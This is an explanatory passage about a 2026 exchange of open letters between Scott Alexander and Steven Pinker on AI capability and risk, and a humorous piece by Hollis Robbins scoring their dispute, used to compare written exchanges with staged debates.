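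In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but had wanted one for another reason. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read Pinker's sentences back to him on a stage, ask "Really?" after each one, and watch him try to defend them. This is a different purpose from informing an audience, but it has some value because it is much harder for a writer to ignore a critic who is standing a few feet away.

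Alexander then responded to Pinker mostly in writing. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow until it becomes all-powerful. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He quoted Pinker's 2023 remark doubting that AI would "improve exponentially" and linked to it so that readers could check it. A debater on a stage can also quote an opponent, but few people in the audience will check the quotation.

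The letters had some of the things Pinker disliked about debates. Alexander attacked Pinker's honour, and Pinker complained that Alexander was taking criticism of his ideas as criticism of himself. The exchange also grew very long. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker's reply of 23 November, repeats his objection to competitive debates and takes 52 minutes to read by its publisher's estimate. A recording of a debate would take longer to watch, but most people would see only a clip or a news report, and journalists would probably choose the put-downs.

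Four days later, Hollis Robbins (2026) published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a humorous piece in the novelist's voice that awards points to each man. It also usefully summarizes their positions. According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. They disagree only about the nature of the machine, which is roughly the disagreement that Field found among the 111 experts. An audience vote for one man or the other would not have shown how much the two agreed on.
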